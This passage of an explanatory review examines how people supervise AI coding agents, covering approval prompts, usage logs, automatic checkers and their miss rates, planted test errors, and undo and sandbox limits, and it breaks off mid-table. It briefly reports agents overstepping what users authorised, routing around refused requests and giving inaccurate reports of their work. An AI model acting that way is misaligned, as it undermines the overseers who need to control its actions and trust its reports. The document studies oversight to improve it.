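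Anthropic also didn't vary how often dangerous commands appeared, so the experiment can't show how much their rarity contributed to people missing them. It does show that a large group of people, asked to approve an agent's actions one by one, let most of the obviously dangerous ones through. In the worked example, a developer who caught so few errors would never find checking worthwhile.

### The approval game

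People did much better in a public browser game in which they approved or denied a coding agent's commands. Wauters (2026), who created the game, analysed more than 40,000 plays, a total of 409,000 decisions, in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*. About 34% of the commands were threats, and the average player missed a third of them. Each play lasts 60 seconds, according to Scale X's *Suffering from Agent Permission Fatigue?*, the post that introduced the game.

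Players caught some threats far more often than others.

| Type of threat | Example | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| Obviously destructive | Deleting every file on the computer | 11.7% |
| Lasting changes | Adding a hidden scheduled task | 23.8% |
| Sending data out or running unknown code | Contacting an unfamiliar server | 33.4% |
| Reaching beyond the task | Reading stored passwords for a cloud service | 35.0% |

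Players most often missed the command "npm run analyze", which 64.7% of them approved. It runs a script stored in the project, and in the game that script sent data to an outside server. The prompt showed only the script's name, but its contents were on the screen just above, in the agent's history. Players missed the three threats hidden behind a familiar script name 52.5% of the time, compared with 28.4% for the other threats that sent data out or ran unknown code.

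Players' vigilance led to false alarms. They blocked a harmless command to delete old build files 45% of the time and a harmless settings change 59% of the time. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands. Seven percent approved every command.

Miss rates rose towards the end of a play, even though a play averages only about ten decisions. Wauters suggests players may have been rushing to fit in a few more commands before time ran out, so the rise isn't good evidence of fatigue.

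Too much else differed to attribute the gap between the game's 66% and the testers' 13.6% to how rare the threats were, though that explanation would fit the experiments on visual search. The players had chosen a game about spotting dangerous commands, whereas the testers thought they were in a study about coding. The players were also racing a clock and lost points for mistakes. The commands differed too, but the gap is widest for the most similar ones, since players caught 88% of the obviously destructive commands.

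The game's players could also sustain a level of suspicion that no developer could. About 34 of every 100 prompts in the game were threats, so a player who blocked a fifth of the safe commands would make about 13 needless blocks. If only one command in 1,000 were dangerous, the same player would block about 200 safe commands for every threat that came up.

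## How do people supervise AI agents in everyday use?

Approval prompts are only one way to supervise an agent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners respond to permission requests, cites interviews in which researchers identified four methods: restricting in advance what the agent may do, planning the work with it, watching it in real time, and reviewing the result. A company that runs an agent can log much of the first three but less of the review.

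### From approving to interrupting

In a February 2026 study of agent autonomy, Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code let every action through automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with about 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user stops it.

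Anthropic's explanation is that people supervise differently as they gain experience. A new user who approves each step can refuse a bad one before it happens, so she rarely has to interrupt. An experienced user lets the agent run and interrupts when something goes wrong. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers who work with coding agents, proposes as a hypothesis for others to test that developers read approval prompts less closely when they watch the agent's output and interrupt as needed.

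A rough calculation suggests that this shift can't explain the whole rise. Suppose each way of working had a fixed interruption rate, and experience only moved people from one to the other. People who approve everything automatically would then have to interrupt in 21% of turns, and everyone else in 1%, for interruptions to rise from 5% to 9% as automatic approval rises from 20% to 40%. A gap that wide seems unlikely, so experienced users probably also interrupt more for other reasons. Anthropic suggests that they may have better instincts for when to step in, or may attempt harder tasks.

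The new and experienced users are also partly different people. The figures on automatic approval cover only users who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before the study appeared averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have disliked approval prompts from the start. If 20 of 100 new users approve everything automatically, and 50 of the other 80 quit before their 750th session, the share who approve automatically rises from 20% to 40% even though nobody changed their habits. Real departures are unlikely to be so one-sided, but some of the rise could occur because users who approve actions manually are more likely to quit.

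Interruptions are an imperfect sign that users are checking an agent's work. Anthropic had Claude classify the reasons for interruptions. In 32% of them, users supplied missing technical context or corrections, and in 17% they stepped in because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users interrupted because they already had enough help. If the same shares hold for experienced users, they interrupt to supply context or corrections in about 3% of turns.

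The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that even experienced users leave more than 90% of turns uninterrupted. This doesn't necessarily mean they are neglecting the agent, since the median turn lasts about 45 seconds and a user can often just wait for the result. But the logs look the same whether a user watches closely and sees nothing wrong or has left the room.

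Anthropic found a similar pattern among customers who build their own agents on its models. A person seemed to be involved in 87% of the agents' actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and in 67% on highly complex ones. The true figures are probably lower, because Claude classified the actions and sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. Approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, although more steps give the agent more chances to go wrong.

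### Do longer runs show that trust lags behind capability?

Most turns stayed short, but the longest got longer. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in 1,000 exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. It rose smoothly, without jumps when new models came out, so Anthropic concludes that better models can't be the only cause. It also concludes that models could already work more independently than users let them, a gap it calls a "deployment overhang".

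The smooth rise is weak evidence that users' beliefs lagged behind the agent's real error rate, although it would fit the experiments that found such a lag. Users may have given the agent harder tasks as they learned what it could do, and Anthropic was improving the product daily. The graph also plots a seven-day average, which would make a sudden change look gradual.

The 99.9th percentile of turn length depends heavily on the mix of users, because only one turn in 1,000 exceeds it. Suppose that 1% of turns come from enthusiasts who give the agent very long jobs, and that nobody else's turns last nearly as long. A tenth of the enthusiasts' turns then exceed the 99.9th percentile. If the enthusiasts' share grows to 2% of turns, only a twentieth of their turns exceed it, so the percentile rises even though no one trusts the agent more than before.

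The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, which Anthropic explains by a change in the mix of users. The number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and people returning from holiday may have switched from hobby projects to more narrowly defined work.

Anthropic also compares its figures with an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI capabilities. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% success rate on tasks that take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic warns that the two measures aren't directly comparable, because METR's measures how long a person would need, not how long the agent runs. A 50% success rate is also a low standard for deciding whether to delegate. In the worked example, the developer should do the job herself once the agent fails more than 23.8% of the time, so she could know exactly what the agent can do and still give it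 only much shorter tasks.

Anthropic's staff seem to have relaxed their supervision as Claude Code improved, with a shorter lag, if any. From August to December, its success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, and the average number of times they intervened per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. But they work for the company that makes it, so they may learn about improvements sooner than other users do.

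### Prompts, plans and bypassed checks

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, compared with the 93% it reported in March. The company takes the high rate as a sign that many users approve prompts by reflex.

A high approval rate alone doesn't show that users approve actions reflexively. If 99 of every 100 proposed actions are harmless and wanted, a user who reads every prompt carefully will approve 99% of them. The testers' approval of most of the planted dangerous commands is much better evidence, because the experimenters knew which answer was right.

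When Claude Code proposes a plan and asks for approval, users reject it 39% of the time, far more often than they reject commands. One decision about a plan can affect hours of later work, and rejecting it wastes little work because the agent hasn't started. Users can also reject a sound plan because they prefer another approach. They would therefore be expected to reject plans more often than commands even if they read both equally carefully. To find out whether they read plans more carefully, one would need to know what share of faulty plans and what share of faulty commands they catch.

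Many permission prompts never appear because users have switched them off. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed, and 62% of users have bypassed them at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands (text commands that control the computer). By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval, and that share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Many of these rules are very broad. For example, a rule that allows any Python script lets the agent do almost anything, because the agent can write the script itself.

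Skipping approval does less harm if the user can undo a mistake. In the autonomy study, only 0.8% of actions by customers' agents appeared irreversible (sending an email to a client, for example). But if each action had a 0.8% chance of being irreversible, a session with 40 actions, roughly the number in a typical Claude Code session, would have about a 27% chance of including at least one irreversible action. Irreversible actions may be rarer in coding, though, and are probably concentrated in certain tasks.

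### An automatic checker as the default

Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code on 14 August 2026, but companies that used Claude Code through an enterprise plan or a cloud provider still had to turn it on themselves. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, recent versions start in auto mode whenever someone opens an interactive session in a terminal or in the code editor VS Code. Users can choose another mode.

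As Anthropic described auto mode in March, the agent can read files and edit those inside the project without review. Shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project go to a checker, which is also a language model. The checker first makes a quick yes-or-no decision that leans towards blocking, then reasons at more length only about actions that fail this test. It sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't persuade it to approve an action.

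When the checker blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually looks for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user has to step in. Software therefore does most of the supervising in this mode, and the user learns about only some of the blocked actions.

In Anthropic's tests, the checker blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 real actions from employees' sessions. It also let through 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true figure could be from about 9% to 30%. Either an employee had refused each of those 52 actions or a later review had flagged it, so the checker may do worse on actions that nobody would notice.

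Anthropic later compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review in May and June 2026. Seriously harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is some evidence in favour of the checker, but users had chosen their own mode, and Anthropic's documentation recommends manual approval for sensitive work and unfamiliar code, where a mistake is likely to do more damage. The comparison also doesn't show how common such harm was across all sessions in each mode, because it covers only flagged ones.

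Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, is convinced by the case for auto mode over constant approval. He worries more about malicious instructions hidden in material the agent reads than about accidental damage.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar mode that OpenAI introduced for Codex in April 2026. Until then, Codex users had to either answer frequent approval prompts or give the agent full access. Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, has made its own automatic checker the default for new users.

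Gomes and McPeak give early figures for Cursor's checker in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*. Most actions never reach it because they are on a list of permitted commands or run in a sandbox, a closed-off environment where they can do little harm. The checker blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews. Users are interrupted at least once in about 7% of chats.

These percentages look alike but measure different things.

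| Figure | Share |
|---|---|
| Permission prompts that Claude Code users reject | 3% |
| Harmless actions that Anthropic's checker blocked in a test | 0.4% |
| Reviewed actions that Cursor's checker blocks | 4% |
| Cursor chats in which the checker leads to an interruption | 7% |

Cursor's 4% includes both dangerous actions and false alarms, so it doesn't show that Cursor's checker is ten times as cautious as Anthropic's. Gomes and McPeak also say that some of Cursor's business customers previously had about 40% of actions blocked, but they don't say how many of those blocks were justified. That figure is a share of actions, so it isn't comparable with the 7% of chats. Their figures show that the checker seldom bothers people, but they don't report what share of dangerous actions it catches.

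Automatic approval will also be weaker evidence of trust now that a checker is the default. In 2025 users had to change a setting to approve everything automatically, but now they may do so without ever having looked at the settings.

### Expertise and direction

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people, from October 2025 to April 2026. Claude read the transcripts and judged who made each decision, how expert the user was at the task, and whether the session succeeded. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take, and 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. When responding to Claude Code's requests, they likewise question many of its plans but few of its commands.

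In a typical session, one prompt led to about five actions by the agent when the user was a novice and 12 when the user was an expert. Much of this gap comes from other differences between the sessions. After accounting for the type and value of the work, the month, the user's occupation and the model family, Anthropic found that each step up its five-point scale of expertise was associated with about 9% more actions per prompt. Over the four steps from novice to expert, that compounds to about 41% more actions, compared with 140% in the raw figures.

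Experts also succeeded more often. Anthropic counted a success as verified if the transcript contained firm evidence, such as passing tests or committed work. Novices had a verified success in 15% of sessions, and users of intermediate skill or above in 28% to 33%. When a session ran into trouble, 60% of novices still achieved at least part of their goal, compared with about 80% of the more skilled users. Most of the benefit came from basic competence in the subject, and knowing how to program mattered less. People in software jobs had a verified success in about 30% of sessions, and people in other jobs in about 26%.

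This is compatible with the experiment by Ma and colleagues, in which novices delegated more than experts did. They looked at who made the decisions, while Anthropic counted actions per prompt. An expert who specifies the data, method and tests in one instruction can set off a long run and still have made the most important choices.

The link between expertise and success may be partly an artefact of the method. Claude judged expertise partly by whether the user corrected the agent or the agent corrected the user, so a session that went badly could make its user look less expert. The success rates also don't account for hidden errors. If a circular model like those in the study by Ma and colleagues passed its tests, and the user thanked the agent and saved the work, Anthropic would probably count the session as a verified success. Novices may be the least likely to notice such errors, so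 the real gap in success between them and experts may be wider than reported.

### What developers say about trust and use

Surveys can reach people who use other companies' agents or none at all. The programming website Stack Overflow asked people in its *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) how much they trusted the output of AI tools and agents in their work, and received 14,304 answers.

| Answer | Share |
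|---|---|
| I trust it when I can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
| I trust it for many tasks, but not for important decisions | 16.3% |
| I trust it for low-risk tasks only | 16.3% |
| I do not trust it for most tasks | 12.3% |
| I trust it for many tasks, including important decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or I do not use AI tools | 0.5% |

People use AI heavily even when they have limited trust in it. According to Ardan Labs' *What the 2026 Developer Survey Reveals About AI Adoption and Trust* (2026), 83% of respondents use at least one AI tool at work. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that 73% of those who use coding assistants or agents use them daily.

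Most of the answers in the table concern how much effort checking takes or how much harm an error would do, as the cost formulas predict. People's choice of tasks also fits the formulas. When developing with AI, 67% use it to write code in areas they know well, where they can judge the result. Only 20% use it to deploy, run or repair live systems, where a mistake could affect customers immediately.

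The huge increase in trust in AI that Stack Overflow reports from 2025 to 2026 may reflect a change in the survey's answer options. In 2025, respondents rated how far they trusted or distrusted AI output, and 46% distrusted it while 33% trusted it (Waters, 2026, *Stack Overflow Survey*). In 2026, they chose the circumstances in which they trust it. A developer who distrusted AI in 2025 could say in 2026 that she trusts it when she can easily verify the output, without having changed her mind.

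Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports a smaller April 2026 survey of 1,100 people. Since the 2025 survey, the share who used agents at work had risen from 31% to 59%, and the share who strongly agreed that accuracy was a concern had fallen from 57% to 47%. People who use AI more seem to trust it more. In Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026), 47% of weekly users and 38% of daily users named lack of trust in the results as a barrier to learning with AI. Familiarity may build trust, or people who trust AI may use it more often.

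In the April survey, 63% said they rarely or never let agents run entirely on their own. This seems to conflict with Claude Code's logs, where a quarter of sessions started with checks bypassed and most users had bypassed some at least once. Part of the explanation is that the quarter is a share of sessions, not people, so a developer who runs ten unchecked sessions a day counts ten times as much as one who runs a single session. People may also overestimate how much they supervise, like the interviewed users who said they watched their agents but had turned to their phones. And some who bypass checks may not consider the agent to be running on its own, because they read its work afterwards.

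Public software projects often accept code written by AI agents without a second person reviewing it. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* examined 230 agent-written pull requests (proposed changes to a shared project) that projects accepted in May and early June 2026. In 44.3% of them, no human reviewer appeared on GitHub, the site that hosts the projects. Some developers will have read the changes before submitting them, so the share that nobody checked is smaller.

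Supervising an agent also takes effort that usage figures don't measure. Most of the developers in *From Delegation to Action Approval* found supervising it demanding even when the agent reduced their workload.

None of these surveys used a random sample. Our World in Data notes that frequent visitors to Stack Overflow are more likely to see its annual survey, so the results may not represent developers in general. The question about using AI tools also changed in 2026, which makes comparisons over time less certain.

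### Unnoticed errors and missing users

Several signs of trouble became less common in Anthropic's data. Users rejected 7% of permission prompts in the March figure and 3% in the August figure. Anthropic's staff intervened less often in each session. Between October 2025 and April 2026, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%.

The agent almost certainly improved over this period, but the logs aren't enough to measure by how much, because the figures would also fall if users noticed fewer of its errors. Measuring the improvement would require examining a random sample of sessions, including those where the user was satisfied.

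Logs also contain little evidence about people who give up on an agent. The closest evidence comes from the expertise study, in which Anthropic counted a troubled session as abandoned if it failed without producing a line of code. Novices abandoned 19% of their troubled sessions, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. That fits the idea that people need some knowledge of a subject to recover from an agent's errors. But someone who abandons a session may return later, so these figures don't show how often an error leads users to stop using an agent for good.

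Laboratory studies of algorithm aversion suggest that some people will stop using an agent after seeing it fail, but there is little field evidence that individuals or firms do this. Stack Overflow's surveys show growing use, but they can't rule it out because they don't follow the same people over time. If a tenth of the 31% of respondents who used agents in 2025 had stopped by April 2026, use would still have reached the reported 59% if new users made up about 31% of respondents.

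The share of people who used neither agents nor other AI tools rose from 14% to 21% between the same two surveys. Some people may have tried AI and stopped using it, but a change in who answered the surveys could also explain the rise. The full 2026 survey, which had far more respondents, implies a figure of about 17%.

Usage logs omit people who never adopt an agent, so they tend to make the public look more trusting of agents than it is. In 2025, 38% of developers had no plans to use agents and 87% worried about their accuracy, according to The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever but trust is slipping*. Some of the 38% may have overestimated how many errors they would encounter, and others may do work where an agent wouldn't help enough to justify checking its output.

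## How should agents be designed when errors are rare and hard to see?

Designers can make an agent's work easier to check, help users catch more errors, reduce the loss from uncaught errors, or show users more accurately how often and where the agent fails. Suppose the developer's agent gets 1% of tasks wrong, but each uncaught error wastes 3,000 minutes. She still needs 30 minutes to do the job by hand and ten to review the agent's work, and she catches 13.6% of errors, as Anthropic's testers did.

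| Design | By hand | Unchecked | Checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| As it stands | 30 min | 30 min | 36 min |
| A review takes 2 minutes instead of 10 | 30 min | 30 min | 28 min |
| A review catches 50% of errors | 30 min | 30 min | 25 min |
| An uncaught error wastes 1,500 minutes | 30 min | 15 min | 23 min |

Checking the agent's work is initially the user's worst option, but it becomes the best if reviews get much quicker or catch half the errors. Halving the loss from an error helps her more than either change, and her best option is then not to check. More accurate beliefs about the agent wouldn't change how long each option takes, but they would help her choose the quickest.

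### Showing users what the agent decided for them

Some hidden errors begin with a decision the user didn't know the agent was making. *Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a teacher who asks an agent for the price of aquarium tickets for a school trip. The agent assumes all the children live in the state. The teacher confirms the price on the aquarium's website and lets the agent buy the tickets, then has to pay a surcharge at the door. If the agent had listed its assumptions, she could have spotted the problem by reading one line.

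In *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026), from Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto, tested such a list while agents were still working. After the interviews with 12 agent users described earlier, they built a side panel called Sidecar. It lists choices that the user's instructions left open, such as the formula a party-planning app uses to calculate how many dishes guests should bring. It also suggests ideas and answers questions, but can't change the agent's work.

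Sixteen people each did one 15-minute task with the panel and another without it. With the panel, they spent 13% of their waiting time on other browser tabs, compared with 35% without it. While the agent was still running, six discovered decisions they didn't want. But participants' median rating of mental demand rose from 2.5 to 5 on a seven-point scale. The study didn't measure how many unwanted decisions people missed or whether they deferred less to the agent. Many said they watched the panel more than the agent's code, so they could have overlooked errors that the panel didn't list.

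Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues measured how seeing several analyses instead of one affected people's beliefs. Their 48 participants, who had some knowledge of statistics, each considered two questions, such as whether having children affects the rate of extramarital affairs. For one question, they saw a single AI-generated analysis that was defensible but gave the highest or lowest result of nine possible analyses. For the other, they saw three or all nine analyses side by side, with a grid of the choices behind each.

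When participants saw several analyses, they gave an extreme result about 28 percentage points less weight. They also took 138 seconds longer and reported a higher mental load. Showing nine analyses instead of three had a smaller and much less certain effect. Participants rarely thought of alternatives on their own, and only six named a specific change to the analysis when asked what they would try next.

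The single analysis was always extreme. A more typical result would have misled people less, so the display would have helped less. The questions also had no correct answer, so the study measured something closer to deference than to overreliance.

Neither study shows how many more errors users would catch, but the formulas give the increase needed to make up for the extra review time. In the example above, a display that adds 138 seconds to every review breaks even on time if it raises the detection rate by about eight percentage points. If an uncaught error wasted only 300 minutes, the detection rate would have to rise by about 85 points. Long displays are therefore worthwhile mainly where errors are serious.

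An agent could keep the list short by showing only the most important decision. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) includes instructions for a model to read the record of an agent's run, pick the decision the user most needs to confirm, and cite one or two pieces of evidence. Which decision matters most depends on the user. One designer in the Sidecar study didn't care which algorithm the agent chose but wanted to know where it had got a font.

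Approval prompts can hide problems in a similar way, because harmless steps can add up to a harmful result. An agent may have permission to read a customer list and to send email, but not to email the list to a stranger. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) found that reviewers approved fewer unsafe actions when they could see the relevant history. A summary of the consequences was associated with even fewer unsafe approvals and with faster decisions, although these estimates were very uncertain. Reviewers with the summary also approved slightly fewer harmless requests. The experiment didn't test wrong summaries, which could mislead people who have stopped reading the evidence.

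Better displays have mixed effects on trust. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a clearer view of an agent's steps made people slightly faster and more confident in their answers. In *Vibe-GUIDE* (2026), a live diagram of a program under construction raised mental demand and lowered trust, while scores on the main test of understanding were similar. Researchers interviewed for *Atlas* (2026) said they delegated more when they could see that an agent's decisions were relevant. One said that when the agent laid out the options, he followed its top recommendation 80% of the time, so seeing alternatives doesn't always stop people from deferring.

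An agent could instead ask about its choices before it starts, but this may make people check less. Participants in *Is That Clear?* (2026) were least likely to notice broken requirements in the parts of a task that the assistant had asked them about. They may have taken the question as a sign that the assistant had understood. The study suggests that the system itself should check those parts more thoroughly.

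### Planting errors on purpose

Designers can also plant known errors and see whether the user catches them. The experiments on training and visual search suggest that this makes people less likely to skip checks and better at finding real errors. Airport screening already uses this method. Finding a real error can have a similar effect. One person interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) said that finding an article the AI had invented "snapped me out of it" and made them check more carefully.

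In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) propose the same method for people who supervise agents. They call the planted errors "canaries" and suggest that an organisation give people who miss them a break, a different task or more training. Someone can also test the agent in a similar way, for example by asking it to summarise a deleted file and checking whether it admits that it can't.

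Planted errors also let a company estimate what share of errors a reviewer catches, which it can't learn from her ordinary record. Suppose the company plants 20 errors, and the reviewer catches eight of those and three real ones. If real errors are as easy to find as planted ones, her detection rate is about 40%, and there were probably seven or eight real errors. But with only 20 planted errors, her true detection rate could be anywhere from 19% to 64%.

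The estimate also fails if the planted errors are unlike the real ones, and Becker and colleagues' results suggest that practice with the planted errors also helps less in that case. A developer who gets good at spotting planted deletions may still miss a changed formula. An error in code can take a different form every time, unlike a letter in a search display, so results from visual search may apply poorly to code.

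Planted errors take up reviewers' time, and someone has to remove any that the reviewers miss. Removal isn't necessary if the errors exist only in the text of a prompt, as in Anthropic's experiment. Reviewers who expect planted errors may also reject more correct work. Mitchell and colleagues add that this monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the results to judge performance.

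### Undo and limits on damage

Undo reduces the loss from an error, but only if someone notices the error in time. In the original worked example, an uncaught error wasted 300 minutes, and the developer could stop checking at error rates below 4.6%. Suppose an undo function reduces the loss to 60 minutes when she notices an error soon enough. If she noticed every error in time without a review, she could skip reviews at error rates up to about 42%. If she noticed only 15% in time, the average loss per error would still be 264 minutes, and the limit on the error rate would rise only to 5.3%.

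Limiting the damage in advance is more effective for hidden errors. An agent that works on a copy can't corrupt the original file, and an agent with a spending limit can't empty an account, even if nobody is watching. A sandbox also limits damage, but Anthropic calls sandboxing "high-maintenance" because users have to configure each new capability, and giving the agent network access breaks the isolation.

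A designer can also add a delay before an email is sent or a deletion becomes permanent. This would help with reflexive mistakes like those in Fleck and Mitroff's experiment, but not with an error the user still can't see a minute later.

Users need to know which actions they can still reverse. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that permission prompts show whether the user can recover from an action. In the study planned in *Task-State Governance* (2026), the experimenter asks for an undo after the agent's first action has taken effect, and the interface must show what it can and can't reverse. *Babysitting AI Agents* instead suggests a "dry run" that previews the whole job before anything happens. This would prevent irreversible damage only if the user finds the error in the preview.

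Some users already limit the damage from errors by approving only the final step. One user in *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026) let an agent prepare outgoing messages under a single rule: "nothing sends without a human". Users in the study accepted such checkpoints but objected when the agent asked about steps they had already approved.

Rules like this one work best when they are explicit. In *DelegationBench* (2026), three models scored between 97.3% and 100% at following written rules about when to act and when to ask, but did less well when the user's wishes were ambiguous. Permissions alone don't specify what the user wants. People in *Let the Agent Do It?* described agents that stayed within their permissions but did more than the task required. The study also notes that agents look for another way to proceed when a user refuses a request.

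### Telling users where the agent fails

A general warning doesn't tell users which results to check, and a stated error rate can differ from the rate in their own work. Describing the kinds of tasks an AI gets wrong is more useful. In a 2023 study by Cabrera and colleagues, such descriptions helped people find the AI's errors and led them to rely on it more where it was accurate. The study's tasks were identifying fake reviews, classifying satellite images and recognising birds.

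In the example with the 1% error rate, suppose 5% of the developer's tasks involve dates. The agent gets 10.5% of these wrong but only 0.5% of the rest. If her reviews catch half of all errors and she can't tell the two kinds of task apart, her best choice is to check everything, which takes an average of 25 minutes per task. If she knows the agent makes more errors on dates, she can do those tasks by hand and delegate the rest unchecked. Her average time then falls to about 16 minutes, even though the agent hasn't improved.

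A supplier needs a lot of data to find patterns in an agent's errors. At an error rate of 1%, 1,000 carefully judged tasks would contain only about ten errors, which may reveal only the most obvious weakness. A description of these patterns may also become outdated when the supplier replaces the model, and users may worry less about anything it doesn't mention. Dreyfuss and Raux found that people assume an AI struggles with whatever they struggle with, so the description is most useful where the agent fails at things people find easy.

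A user also needs to know what went wrong in a particular run. *Babysitting AI Agents* notes that she must either rely on the agent's own report, which may be inaccurate, or read through the log of its steps. Mitchell and colleagues suggest comparing the agent's summary with the log. In the earlier example of the missing database, this comparison could have shown that the agent skipped some of the tests.

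### Should people still approve each action?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that current agents weaken the abilities people need to supervise them. A user has to pursue her own goal, judge the agent's steps and foresee their consequences, while the agent produces material faster than she can read it. She begins to approve the agent's steps out of habit and, like the operators Bainbridge described, loses skill through lack of practice. If developers train agents on these approvals, they may reward confident, easily skimmed summaries that tired people accept.

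The evidence for habitual approval is strong, because Anthropic's testers approved most of the planted dangerous commands. The evidence for a lasting loss of skill is weaker. Mitchell and colleagues wrote a position paper without an experiment of their own, relying on research about older automation and other uses of AI. They describe the effect on training as a potential problem and give no evidence that it is already happening. The testers' catch rate fell within a session, which is too short to reflect months of lost practice. To test for a loss of skill, researchers would have to follow people over time and compare those who supervise agents with those who still do the work themselves.

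A search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise. The paper gives this difference in reply to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Experienced Claude Code users supervise the agent differently from new ones, but the logs don't show whether they catch more of its errors.

Mitchell and colleagues want designers and employers to support the person supervising the agent. That person could write down their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, review related changes together, take enforced breaks, and regularly do the task without AI. Writing down a view first might have helped the analysts in the deference trial. But taking 30 seconds to do this for each of the roughly 40 actions in a typical coding session would add 20 minutes, so it makes sense only for a few important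 decisions. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that users may dislike systems that reduce overreliance.

Anthropic argues for replacing most approvals with an automatic checker. It says the checker is a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise run the agent without checks, but "arguably a regression" for those who approve every action carefully. The checker missed 17% of real overreaching actions, so a person would have to catch more than 83% of them to do better. The testers fell far short of that, though on different commands. Few people are likely to stay that careful through dozens of routine prompts, but a specialist who reviews one change to a payment system might.

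Poor prompts are also part of the problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files, and failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. Users had turned on automatic approval in 80 cases, which Anthropic can cite as evidence that people don't want to approve every action. In 31 cases the prompt was uninformative, like the one in the approval game that showed only a script's name. Mitchell and her colleagues can cite those cases as evidence that designers haven't given users a fair chance to review what agents do.

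### What an automatic checker misses

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker detected that the action was dangerous but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. For example, if a user asks the agent to "clean up" a proposed change, the agent might overwrite the project's history, a related action that the user didn't authorise.

The checker also doesn't judge the quality of the work. It skips edits inside the project because users can review and reverse them later. A fixed number in place of a spreadsheet formula, or a circular model like those in the study by Ma and colleagues, could therefore pass unchecked. Users who stop reading changes because the checker is on will be less protected against such errors than before.

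Anthropic had to balance missed dangers against false alarms. The checker's quick first stage missed 6.6% of overreaching actions and blocked 8.5% of harmless ones. With the slower second stage, it missed 17% of overreaching actions and blocked 0.4% of harmless ones. If one action in 1,000 were dangerous, adding the second stage would let through about one more dangerous action per 10,000 actions and avoid about 800 needless blocks. That is better if the agent only has to retry after a false block, but it may be worse if the agent can delete a company's customer records.

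The checker could also help people focus on the actions most likely to be dangerous. With the same figures, about 17% of the actions it blocks would be dangerous, compared with 0.1% of all actions. A person who reviewed only the blocked actions would find threats much more often, which should make her less likely to miss them. In Claude Code, however, the user sees few of the blocked actions. A person who reviewed only blocked actions also wouldn't see the dangerous ones that the checker allows, so she would still need to review a random sample of all allowed actions.

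The two sides therefore partly agree. Mitchell and colleagues also propose automatic checks for properties that don't require human judgment, and Anthropic doesn't recommend its checker as a replacement for careful review of high-stakes systems. But Anthropic mainly wants to stop dangerous actions with few interruptions, while Mitchell and her colleagues mainly want people to remain able to judge the work. Neither an automatic checker nor clicking "approve" without reading helps preserve that ability.

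It remains unclear who is responsible for a harmful action that the checker allows. Anthropic tells users to stay aware of the remaining risk and to decide which tasks to run this way. Mitchell and her colleagues object that oversight already falls almost entirely on users, who lack the means to do it. Stanford HAI's *Designing Loyalty* points out that it matters to users whether the developer, the deploying organisation or the user decides how independently an agent works.

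When a supplier sets the default but the user bears most of the loss, their interests differ much as the employee's and employer's do in the earlier model. The supplier has more reason to reduce needless blocks than missed dangers, because needless blocks annoy customers immediately and missed dangers often go unnoticed. Publishing both error rates would let users judge the balance between them. A log of what the checker allowed would make it easier to trace responsibility afterwards, though neither measure would settle who has to pay for a loss.

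### How independently should an agent work?

A more capable agent doesn't have to work more independently. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay published by the Knight Institute at Columbia University, treats autonomy as a design decision separate from capability. It describes five roles the user can have as the agent becomes more autonomous: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer.

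The essay illustrates these roles with one agent and one research report. As an operator, the user plans the work and the agent helps when she asks. As a collaborator, she divides the tasks with the agent and can edit its work or take over. As a consultant, she lets the agent plan and carry out the work, but it asks for her preferences and expert knowledge. A very capable agent could work in any of these ways, while one that can use only a calculator could safely run all day without supervision.

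The essay doesn't test which role works best, but the cost formulas suggest that this depends on the task. Tomašev and colleagues also argue that oversight should match the task, and they propose stricter limits on authority and liability for actions that are hard to reverse. Reversibility and ease of verification together give a rough guide to choosing a role.

| | Easy to undo | Hard to undo |
|---|---|---|
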